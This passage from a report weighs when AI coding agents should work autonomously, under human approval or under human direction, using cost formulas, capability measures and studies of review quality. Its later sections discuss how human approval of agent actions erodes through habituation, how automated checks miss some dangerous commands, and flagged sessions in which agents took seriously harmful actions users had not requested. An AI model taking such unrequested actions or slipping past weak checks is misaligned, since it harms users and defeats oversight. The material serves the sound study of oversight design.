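Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of changes contain a serious fault (*p*), each such fault costs $10,000 (*L*) and each review costs $50 (*c*). If the reviewer catches half of the serious faults, approval saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $100 per change, which is more than the review costs. If she catches 15 per cent, it saves $30, and the company would be better off without it. The break-even point is 25 per cent. A team needs to measure the share of serious faults its reviewers catch, because approval records look the same whether that share is high or low.

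A boundary can change the answer by lowering *L*. Suppose the company releases each change to one customer in twenty, and software automatically withdraws it if errors rise. If this cuts the loss from $10,000 to $2,000, even the better reviewer saves only $20 per change.

| Arrangement | Cost of review | Expected loss | Total per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Approval, reviewer catches 50% | $50 | $100 | $150 |
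| Approval, reviewer catches 15% | $50 | $170 | $220 |
| Boundary, no approval | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Boundary and approval, reviewer catches 50% | $50 | $20 | $70 |

The table excludes the cost of building and maintaining the boundary. With these figures, the boundary alone beats approval alone if it costs less than $110 per change. A busy team can spread that cost over hundreds of changes a month, but it has to pay for review on every change.

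The formula compares only two of the three models. Human direction takes more of an engineer's time, but it can lower *p* because the engineer notices that the request is unclear while still working on it. Suppose a product manager asks for refunds to be "fair" when a customer returns part of a discounted order. An agent has perhaps a 30 per cent chance of building the wrong thing. A reviewer might catch only 20 per cent of those errors, because the code does what it appears to do and the doubt is about whether that is the right thing. Approval then costs $50 plus an expected loss of $2,400. If an engineer directs the work for $800 and reduces the chance of error to 5 per cent, the total is $1,300, including the expected loss.

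Architecture is a more extreme case. If nobody can tell a good proposal from a bad one until years later, *d* is close to zero and approval achieves almost nothing. Under human direction the decision is just as hard to check, but the people who will work with the system understand why it was designed that way, which helps them change course when the consequences appear.

### Where the formula misleads

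An average estimated from past faults can miss *rare catastrophic losses*. Suppose that 199 of every 200 serious faults cost $5,000 each, and the other exposes the card database and costs $10 million. The true average is about $55,000. A team that reviews 100 past serious faults has roughly a 61 per cent chance of finding no $10 million fault, and would then put *L* at $5,000. With *p* at 2 per cent and *d* at 15 per cent, the team would calculate that approval saves $15 per change, when it really saves about $165.

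If a single fault could bankrupt the company, an average over thousands of changes is the wrong measure, because the company may not survive to make them. Approval that catches half of such faults still lets the other half through, so it would be better to remove the access that makes the loss possible.

The formula also treats every change separately, but an agent that gets a rounding rule wrong may repeat the fault everywhere. If 200 changes each carry an independent 2 per cent chance of a fault, the company can expect about four faults. If instead there is a 2 per cent chance that a single error affects all 200, the average is still four, but the company gets either no faults or 200 at once. That is worse if the people who have to repair the faults can't handle so many together.

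Shared faults make sampling more attractive. A reviewer who catches a fault 15 per cent of the time has an 80 per cent chance of catching it at least once in ten changes that share it. Reviewing ten changes costs $500, compared with $10,000 for all 200. But she has to read the sample before the batch goes out. The calculation also assumes that each reading is an independent chance to notice the fault, and a mistake that looks reasonable to her the first time may well look reasonable all ten times.

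For a new agent or a new kind of task, nobody knows *p*, but managers can still calculate how high it must be for approval to be worth its cost. If *d* is 50 per cent, *L* is $10,000 and *c* is $50, the threshold is 1 per cent. They then have to judge only whether the true rate is below that, and without a record of the agent's work on such tasks, they will rarely have grounds for confidence that it is. Approval is the sensible starting point, partly because reviewing the agent's work creates that record.

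The most serious difficulty is probably that no single team bears all the harm. Suppose a faulty change costs the team that made it $2,000 in repairs, and costs shopkeepers, the support desk and the banks another $18,000. If *d* is 50 per cent, approval saves $200 per change overall but only $20 for the team, so the team has no reason to spend $50 on it. The team may be honest about its figures, since it never receives the other bills. Someone with responsibility across the company should set *L*, and should include harm to outsiders even if they will never claim for it. This is hardest for harms spread thinly over many people, such as a small loss of privacy for a million people.

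### What time horizons settle

Choosing a model by how capable AI has become would be simpler. The best-known measure of capability is METR's *time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that public AI models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, AI models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

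These results show that a well-specified repair that would take an engineer a morning is well within current models' abilities, so inability is now a poor reason to keep such work under human direction. An occasional AI failure also doesn't by itself justify requiring human approval, because engineers' own changes fail too. An engineer reviewing an agent that is better than her at the task may also have a low *d*.

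The horizon isn't enough to decide whether work should take effect unreviewed, because it measures how often tasks are completed, while *p* also depends on how many failures are caught. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, half of them correct, and every correct one passes the automated tests. If the tests stop 90 per cent of the wrong changes, 50 correct ones and five wrong ones get through, so *p* is about 9 per cent (treating every wrong change as a serious fault). To bring *p* down to the 2 per cent in the cost example, the tests would have to stop 98 per cent of wrong changes. With the original tests, an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time would bring *p* down to about 2.4 per cent. Better tests and better agents can therefore partly substitute for each other, but completing a task half the time doesn't by itself justify letting an agent act without review.

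METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an explanatory page that predates the November update, corrects common misreadings. A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run alone. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50 per cent horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. For example, an agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A company's dependency updates could all be tasks at which the agent always succeeds, and its migrations all tasks at which it always fails.

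Reliability matters more when nobody reviews the work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and leaves reliable performance unmeasured. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is considerably shorter, but no 99 per cent horizon. Measuring that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the true 99 per cent horizon to follow a similar trend. This is plausible, but a similar growth rate would not show how long that horizon is today.

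METR's tasks are also tidier than most engineering. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when scored on the whole result. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that very few of the tasks punish mistakes, which METR acknowledges. The success rates therefore carry almost no information about *L*.

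Results from real workplaces are much lower. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time on OpenAI's own work is therefore probably closer to two hours than to 27. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests, and AI research may well be harder to delegate than routine maintenance. Even so, the gap is far too large for a company to assume that METR's number applies to its own work.

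Work that looks finished can also mislead reviewers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that people must substantially correct. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for employees.

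Models perform worst on the tasks that depend most on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models are improving at this task, however. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), one recent model was borderline above METR's bar, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Because there are so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict when a company could hand over its architecture choices to a model.

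### Published schemes compared

Several published schemes are meant to speed up the choice of model. They differ mainly in which criterion they prioritize, and each leads to poor choices where another criterion matters more.

OpenAI's delegate, review and own table sorts work by lifecycle phase, which is convenient because teams are often organised that way. But correcting a dashboard chart and correcting a refund calculation both fall in the build phase, even though they may need different models. The table is therefore better for identifying activities than for choosing a model for each one.

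The security template sorts activities by *risk*. People approve actions that could do wide or lasting damage, and AI handles the rest within limits. This separates the dashboard from the refunds, but it is less useful for choosing between human approval and human direction. An architecture choice and a schema migration are both high-risk, yet only the migration can be rehearsed so that someone can judge it before approving it.

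Holkeri sorts by task, asking whether people can define "done", whether they trust the automated checks, and whether review would take longer than the agent saves. This works well for architecture, because Holkeri recommends that people steer ambiguous work throughout. But a clearly defined task can still cause harm. An agent told to "delete every customer record older than seven years" could do exactly that and destroy records that a court has asked for. Holkeri also ranks agents by how much they do before returning to a person, so Uber's test-repair system counts as an autonomous teammate. In this report's terms, it is human-approved because developers accept each fix.

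Bosch and colleagues' hypothesis matches an agent's authority to the organisation's *ability to check and contain it*. It is the closest of the four to the cost formula, because *d* and *L* both depend on the organisation as well as the task. It is also the hardest to apply, because a company has to assess itself honestly.

One reasonable way to combine them is to list activities by phase, use Holkeri's definition of "done" to identify the work an engineer should direct, and then use risk and cost to choose between approval and autonomy for the rest. If two schemes lead to different models for an activity, it probably contains two decisions that should be listed separately.

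### The payments company's assignments

The managers follow that order and split several rows along the way.

| Activity | Model | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Bounded autonomous for internal pages; human-approved for public ones | Colleagues correct internal mistakes cheaply, but shopkeepers act on what public pages say about fees |
| Test writing | Bounded autonomous for new tests; human-approved for deleting or loosening one | Software can check a new test against a known fault, but a deleted test weakens every activity that relied on it |
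| Dependency updates | Bounded autonomous for small updates; human-approved for major versions | An approver learns little from a small update |
| Bug fixes in the internal dashboard | Human-approved until someone confirms that it uses only a copy of the data, then bounded autonomous | Staff notice errors within a day and engineers can easily restore the old version |
| Refund logic: what a customer is owed | Human-directed | The goal is unclear until someone decides what is fair, and that person must answer for it |
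| Refund logic: whether the code pays it | Human-approved | The goal is clear by this stage, but few tests cover partial refunds |
| Database schema migration | Human-approved, for both the plan and the live run | A mistake could destroy records, but a rehearsal gives the approver good evidence |
| Production deployment | Human-approved | Card systems need documented approval, and some faults raise no alarm |
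| Incident diagnosis | Bounded autonomous for diagnosis, and for isolating a machine during an attack; restarts depend on the service | Diagnosis changes nothing, and delay is expensive |
| Access permissions | Human-approved; human-directed for agents' accounts | Authorised staff must approve privileges, and an agent shouldn't plan its own limits |
| Architecture choice | Human-directed | Evidence arrives too late for an approver to judge a finished proposal |

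Three of these were close calls. For *dependency updates*, approval might catch malicious code hidden in a new version of an outside library by a criminal who has taken it over. The company's tests wouldn't look for such code, and the loss could be enormous. But the approver sees little more than a new version number and the supplier's notes. If one update in 10,000 is malicious, a malicious one costs $5 million, and an approver would spot one in a hundred of them, approval saves an average of $5 per update. Known security holes also stay open while updates wait for approval.

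The managers choose autonomy for small updates and make the agent wait several days before taking any that isn't urgent, so that other users have time to discover a bad one. A signed blanket approval covers security fixes to card systems. Other small updates to those systems reach customers only after the release manager approves the deployment. An engineer must approve major versions before the merge, because they often change how a library behaves and she can usefully judge whether the company's own code still works with them.

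*Production deployment* suits human approval better than autonomy, although the formula favours autonomy. With a gradual release that cuts *L* to $2,000, approval saves $20 per change and costs $50. But a gradual release limits the damage only if something visibly goes wrong. A change that makes refunds three per cent too small produces no error, so the software would release it to everyone. The company had also decided that a person would approve changes to live card systems.

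The managers keep human approval and try to make it cheaper. If the release manager approves ten changes together for $50, review costs $5 per change and is worth the money even if she catches only one in eight serious faults. She will probably catch a smaller share of faults when reviewing ten changes together than when reviewing one, so the managers limit the batch size. They would have chosen autonomy for systems that handle neither money nor card data.

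The managers disagree most about *restarting a failed service*. If an outage at 3 a.m. costs $500 a minute and an engineer needs ten minutes to wake up and understand the problem, the delay alone makes approval cost $5,000. Even if the agent chooses the wrong remedy one time in ten, each error costs $20,000 and the engineer catches 60 per cent of them, approval saves only $1,200 on average. But a restart erases whatever the service held in memory, and if an attack caused the outage, that may have been the only evidence of what the attacker did.

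They let the agent restart services that have no connection to card data, but require the on-call engineer's approval to restart the payment service. They calculate that this policy loses money in an ordinary outage. The head of security accepts the loss because the calculation doesn't include the cost of never discovering how an intruder got in.

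## Keeping AI under an engineer's direct control

The payments company kept three decisions under human direction: what it owes a customer after a refund, what agents' accounts can access, and how to structure its systems.

### How the work runs

Before opening the AI tool, the engineer writes down what is wrong, what must not change and what she doesn't yet know. The order matters because a plausible draft tends to crowd out other ideas. She then asks the tool for options, a draft or an explanation. She adopts, edits or discards the result before choosing the next step herself.

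Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 more for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. One of the 13 reorganised unfamiliar code himself and used an agent only to explain how the parts fitted together. Another gave an agent a long set of instructions but told it to "do just step 1", which left the decision about step 2 to him.

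When an engineer wants options, it helps to ask more than one agent, because a single agent's options may all share the same mistaken premise. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had several agents work on a plan and used their disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions.

### Settings that enforce it

The developer who was reorganising the code got annoyed when the agent changed a file he was in the middle of editing. He hadn't asked for that, but the agent had permission to edit his files. Three settings keep changes in the engineer's hands, and the first would have prevented this one:

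- *Read-only tools*: the agent can search code and documents but can't change them.
- *No commit rights*: a *commit* is a set of changes recorded in the repository's history, and only the engineer can make one. The agent must not run under her login, or it could commit in her name.
- *Suggestions applied by hand*: drafts appear in a separate window, and she copies or retypes the parts she wants.

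*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested a much stricter arrangement on students. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code, answered only questions about syntax, and gave snippets of at most five lines. That is too strict for most professional work, since an AI that can't read the code can't explain it. Read access is usually worth granting unless the files contain payment card data or passwords.

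These settings ensure that nothing takes effect until the engineer adopts it. They can't make her understand what she adopts.

### When direct control is worth the time

Unclear goals and new architecture are the usual reasons for human direction. There are three others.

In *safety-critical code*, someone has to be able to diagnose a failure that the tests missed. Human direction leaves a person who knows how the code works, though it doesn't make the code correct, since engineers write faults too. *Learning* is a reason to keep direct control even when an agent would do the job better, just as a trainee surgeon needs to operate. Some decisions also require *reasons* that a person can defend. If a shopkeeper asks why a partial refund left her three dollars short, an engineer needs to be able to justify the rule, not just say that the AI recommended it.

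### An architecture choice, step by step

Suppose the payments company runs payments, refunds and reports as one program with one database. At the end of each month, shopkeepers request large reports and card payments slow down. The chief architect has to decide whether to split the program into separate services.

She first writes a page on the problem. Payments must stay fast, card data must not spread to more systems, and only two engineers are available to run anything new at night. She doesn't know how closely refunds and payments depend on each other.

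She gives an agent read-only access to the repository and asks it to explain those dependencies. The agent lists 14 places where the refund code reads payment records directly. She checks four of them and finds that one is old code that never runs, which is a reason to check the other ten.

Next she asks two agents separately for options, including changing nothing, and when each would be best. Both recommend separate services. One also mentions the smaller change of keeping the single program and running reports from a copy of the database. She asks for the best argument against the split and gets a useful one: if the refund service fails halfway through a refund, the two services can have conflicting records of whether the customer has the money.

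She has an agent build a throwaway test of the smaller change with invented data. In the test, payments stay fast while reports run. She chooses the copy for reasons the agents could not weigh properly, mainly that her two night engineers already struggle with their existing services.

Finally, she writes the decision record herself, covering the choice, the rejected options, and what would change her mind, such as the refund team growing past ten people. If she can't write the reasons without asking the AI for them, she hasn't really made the decision. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that participants in a 22-person focus group on the future of software architecture described the danger as accepting responsibility for parts of a system without fully understanding them.

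From this point on, the work is no longer human-directed. Setting up the copy is a database change, which an agent can plan and carry out with a person's approval.

### Where practitioners draw the line

Most practitioners control the design and have AI write much of the code. Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers, 11 of whom were doing more than debugging. All 11 controlled the design: eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised an agent's draft, and one had an agent polish a plan he had written.

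The developers were less consistent about checking the code. Nine working within their expertise reviewed every change. Three working on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, though they closely watched what the program did. An agent most easily gains real authority on tasks like these, where the developer knows least. These observations date from 2025, and the survey deliberately recruited people interested in AI tools.

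A much larger data set has a similar pattern. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026 for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in a typical session but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An AI model classified the decisions. The analysis left out sessions that ran without a person present, so people's share of all decisions is probably lower. Strict human direction, in which the engineer also chooses each step in carrying out the plan, looks like a minority practice.

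IBM Think's *How one IBM architect actually uses AI coding tools day to day* describes how Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, gives an AI agent more freedom on new projects than on bug fixes. He starts a new project by writing down its purpose and constraints and working through a plan with the agent. He then gives it almost complete freedom inside that project's repository and turns to something else. For a bug, he makes the agent reproduce the fault first, checks that it has, and watches each change. In every case he makes the commits himself, to force himself to take ownership of what counts as done.

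An engineer can keep control of commits without directing the work. Goodhart commits the first version of a new project unedited and then reworks it piece by piece, so that first commit is more a save point than a judgement of quality. Judged by who chooses the next step, his new projects resemble the human-approved model, while his debugging is closer to direct control.

Goodhart also gives agents more freedom when the problem is less defined. This seems to contradict the advice to direct ambiguous work, but the difference is probably how much harm a wrong guess can do. Nobody depends on a new repository, so he can use a bad first version to discover what he wants. An engineer can't experiment that way with an ambiguous change to live refund rules. Goodhart admits that with three projects running at once, he finds it harder to keep any one problem in his head.

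### What happens to skill

The best-known experiment on learning is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. All the participants then took a quiz without AI.

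Anthropic's summary gives average quiz scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the others. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The largest difference was on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

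How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
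| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those keener to learn may simply have asked more questions. But all of these people used a chat assistant and submitted the answer themselves, which a manager would call human-directed, and some of them still learned very little.

Balepur and colleagues compared control and delegation more directly by having 54 computer science students build a small web game with either the restricted chatbot or an agent that edited their files. Students who used the agent built the game faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their games using only the chatbot, the agent group did slightly better, despite starting from better code. Most students still preferred the agent.

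The effect can be modest when the program is small. Oertel and colleagues had 35 students, academics and developers write one short program by hand and another with a chat assistant, then look for faults that the researchers had planted in each. People found 88.5 per cent of the faults in code they had written and 80 per cent in code they had produced with AI. They also spent about 30 seconds longer searching the AI-assisted code, but the assistant had saved them ten minutes of writing. This is a good trade for a small program that nobody will touch again. The trade is worse if a missed fault is expensive or if engineers must return to the code many times.

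A manager can't tell from AI-assisted work whether an engineer is losing skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their assisted results overstated what they could do alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people with very different skill can produce the same AI-assisted output, depending on whether AI replaced their practice or added to it. Contests that ban AI appear to reveal the difference in skill.

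AI can also extend what people can do. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 37 per cent of 331 Microsoft developers described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and developers also reported learning new skills. These are self-reports, and the puzzle results are a reason for caution, but they are compatible with the Trio experiment, where people who asked for explanations did well.

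### The ironies of automation

All these experiments are too short to show what happens to experienced engineers after years of leaving the work to AI, which is the question that matters most for supervision. The classic argument about this comes from studying industrial automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers factories and power stations where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over.

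Bainbridge argued that automation removes the routine work and leaves the operator to handle emergencies. But operators learned to handle emergencies by doing the routine work, and skills decline without use. Since they take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual when they have had the least practice. The first generation of supervisors may manage well because they used to run the plant by hand, but Bainbridge worried that they were "riding on their skills", which later generations wouldn't have.

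Operators of an automated plant also lose their knowledge of its current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm hasn't had that preparation. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator monitoring it can't reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong.

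The argument is weaker for software than for a chemical plant, because an engineer can usually restore the old version and then take her time reading the code, and she can ask a second AI to explain it. It applies most during an outage, when the payments company's on-call engineer has minutes to decide whether the agent's diagnosis is right.

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

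### What direct control costs in speed

Early evidence suggested that closely supervised AI might not save time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

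That result, now out of date, concerned models from early 2025 and developers who knew their projects extremely well. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 and estimated that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for ten returning developers and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand, so the true gain was probably larger.

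METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median claim was 3 times for speed with AI and 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work. METR's staff, who know how badly people misjudged AI's effect on their work in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value.

When an engineer directs the AI herself, the time she spends thinking limits how much faster she can work. Suppose a job takes eight hours by hand, including three hours of framing the problem and judging possible answers. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the job still takes three hours, so she can never be more than about 2.7 times as fast. Delegation can reduce those three hours too. As models improve, human-directed work therefore gets faster but falls further behind delegated work.

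### Two ways it goes wrong

An engineer who accepts drafts without reading them has direct control in name only. Ten participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment admitted to checking generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Typical signs of this are that the engineer accepts long drafts within seconds, always takes the first option, and keeps decision records that repeat the AI's wording.

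The opposite failure is control that adds only delay. Finished drafts wait while the engineer reads everything carefully and changes nothing that matters. Signs of this failure include a clear goal, good automated tests, and edits that affect only style. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

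A high adoption rate is consistent with either failure. A better test is to pick a piece of recently adopted code and ask the engineer, without AI, what it is for and what would happen if a particular line changed. Balepur and colleagues used similar questions. If she can't answer and the company needs someone who can, she should work in smaller pieces and write down her own reasons first. If nobody needs to know the answer, the activity should move to another model of human oversight.

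### How much work to reserve

The case for keeping very little work under an engineer's direct control has become strong. Public models can now often complete well-specified tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer over 24 hours unaided. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

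A company that insists on directing such work line by line gives up most of this gain, and may not protect the skill that matters most. In Anthropic's session data, people outside software occupations reached verified success in 26 per cent of sessions, against 30 per cent for software professionals. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Novices in the task reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, against 28 to 33 per cent for everyone from intermediate level up. For example, an accountant who knows how refunds should appear in the books may direct an agent better than a programmer who doesn't.

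These figures measure whether the session achieved its goal, but not whether anyone could repair the result six months later without help. It would be sensible for the payments company to reserve decisions, rather than typing, for its engineers, and to maintain their skills through practice instead of keeping whole activities under human direction. Each month, its on-call engineers could diagnose one rehearsed outage with the agent switched off, and its payments engineers could fix one refund fault by hand. At four hours per person, this would take about 2.5 per cent of their working time.

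## Approving work that AI directs

The payments company required human approval for several of its riskier activities, including work on refund code, schema migrations and production deployments. The managers still have to decide when the agent should stop for approval, and make sure the approver can tell a good result from a bad one.

### Four places to stop the work

An *approval point* is a place where work stops until someone accepts or rejects it. For example, an agent changing how a company calculates partial refunds could stop before running each command, after drafting a plan, after writing the code, or before the new version reaches customers.

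| Approval point | What the approver sees | What she can still prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | One command or file edit, usually with little context | That action, before it has any effect | Seconds each time, but possibly hundreds of interruptions a day |
| Plan | The intended steps and the reasons for them | A wrong approach, before the agent spends time on it | A few minutes per task |
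| Code change | Every line that differs, with test results | A fault entering the shared code | Perhaps half an hour per change |
| Release | A batch of merged changes, with results from a trial or rehearsal | Harm to customers | Little per change in a batch, but finished work has to wait |

Of the four, only approval of single actions can stop harm the agent does while working. If the agent uploads a customer list to a public website while investigating refunds, the list will still be public even if the pull request it opens later is flawless. But someone who approves 60 harmless commands one at a time may never notice that together they put the wrong refund rule into effect, a mistake she would probably have seen in a plan.

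A reviewer can approve a plan quickly because a wrong idea takes up only a few lines. But the approval covers only what the agent intends to do, and the agent may find halfway through that the plan doesn't work. The approval should therefore lapse if the agent needs to access a system that isn't in the plan or reorder irreversible steps.

A code review shows the approver the most detail, but it comes late. An approver who dislikes the whole design may be reluctant to reject 600 finished lines. At release, she can see how the software behaves, but if refunds are wrong, someone has to work out which of ten changes caused the error.

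Few activities need all four kinds of approval. For refund code, the company requires approval of the plan and the code change, and then the release manager approves the deployment as usual. It requires approval of individual actions only for the few commands that would be very hard to undo.

### How well people approve single actions

Anthropic has published the most detailed data on single-action approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who see many such prompts stop paying close attention. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user.

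Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with evidence that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans. About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Users rejected 3 per cent of prompts and 39 per cent of plans, which suggests but doesn't prove that they read plans and ignore prompts. Most commands an agent runs are routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Plans often involve preferences, so a user may reject a sound one because she wants something else. To tell whether users approve prompts carefully or out of habit, someone has to know which prompts were dangerous.

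Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while the check's success rate stayed flat.

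People also added very little to the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it allowed, so a typical tester placed behind the check would have caught about 5 per cent of what it missed. In the cost formula, *d* for that extra approval is 0.05, so the approval is worth having only if it costs almost nothing or the possible loss is enormous. The check isn't enough by itself either. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

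There are good reasons to be cautious about these percentages. Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to it. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where destroying a database would have done them no harm, and engineers are probably more careful with their own systems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a difference between groups of people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

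Data from real use are consistent with this. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the sessions, and users of the two modes may have been doing different work.

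These flaws probably don't reverse the main result. Even if engineers at work were three times as alert as the testers, they would catch only about 41 per cent of dangerous commands. That is a strong reason to stop asking people about routine commands and to rely on automated checks and boundaries instead. The experiment is much weaker evidence about code review, where the approver sees finished work and expects to find faults. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

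### How well people review AI-written code

People do seem to look harder at code than at prompts, though there are signs of the same drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on public projects. They approved 27.9 per cent of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Most of the other reviews left comments without a verdict. Detailed comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise over those months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

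Reviewers may instead have become more approving because the agents improved. The study did not measure the quality of the agents' code. Yu and colleagues think habit is more likely, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less, but someone who has learned that an agent's code is usually sound could reasonably approve more and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same trend after allowing for the date and size of each change, but it draws on the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

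Researchers also disagree about whether people are reviewing AI's code more or less than they used to. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who set the agent to work; the equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5 per cent. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as independent, and less if not.

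*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent pull requests. That high figure probably reflects which projects use agents most. In projects with both agent and human-written pull requests, 29 per cent of the agents' went unreviewed, compared with 35 per cent of the human-written ones. The larger difference was in who reviewed them. Among reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 8 per cent of the agents' and 25 per cent of the human-written ones, and AI took part in the rest.

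All these studies count reviews and approvals but don't test whether the reviewers were right. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested this by having 385 participants each accept or reject a proposed code revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. A label attributing the revision to AI or to a person made no statistically supported difference.

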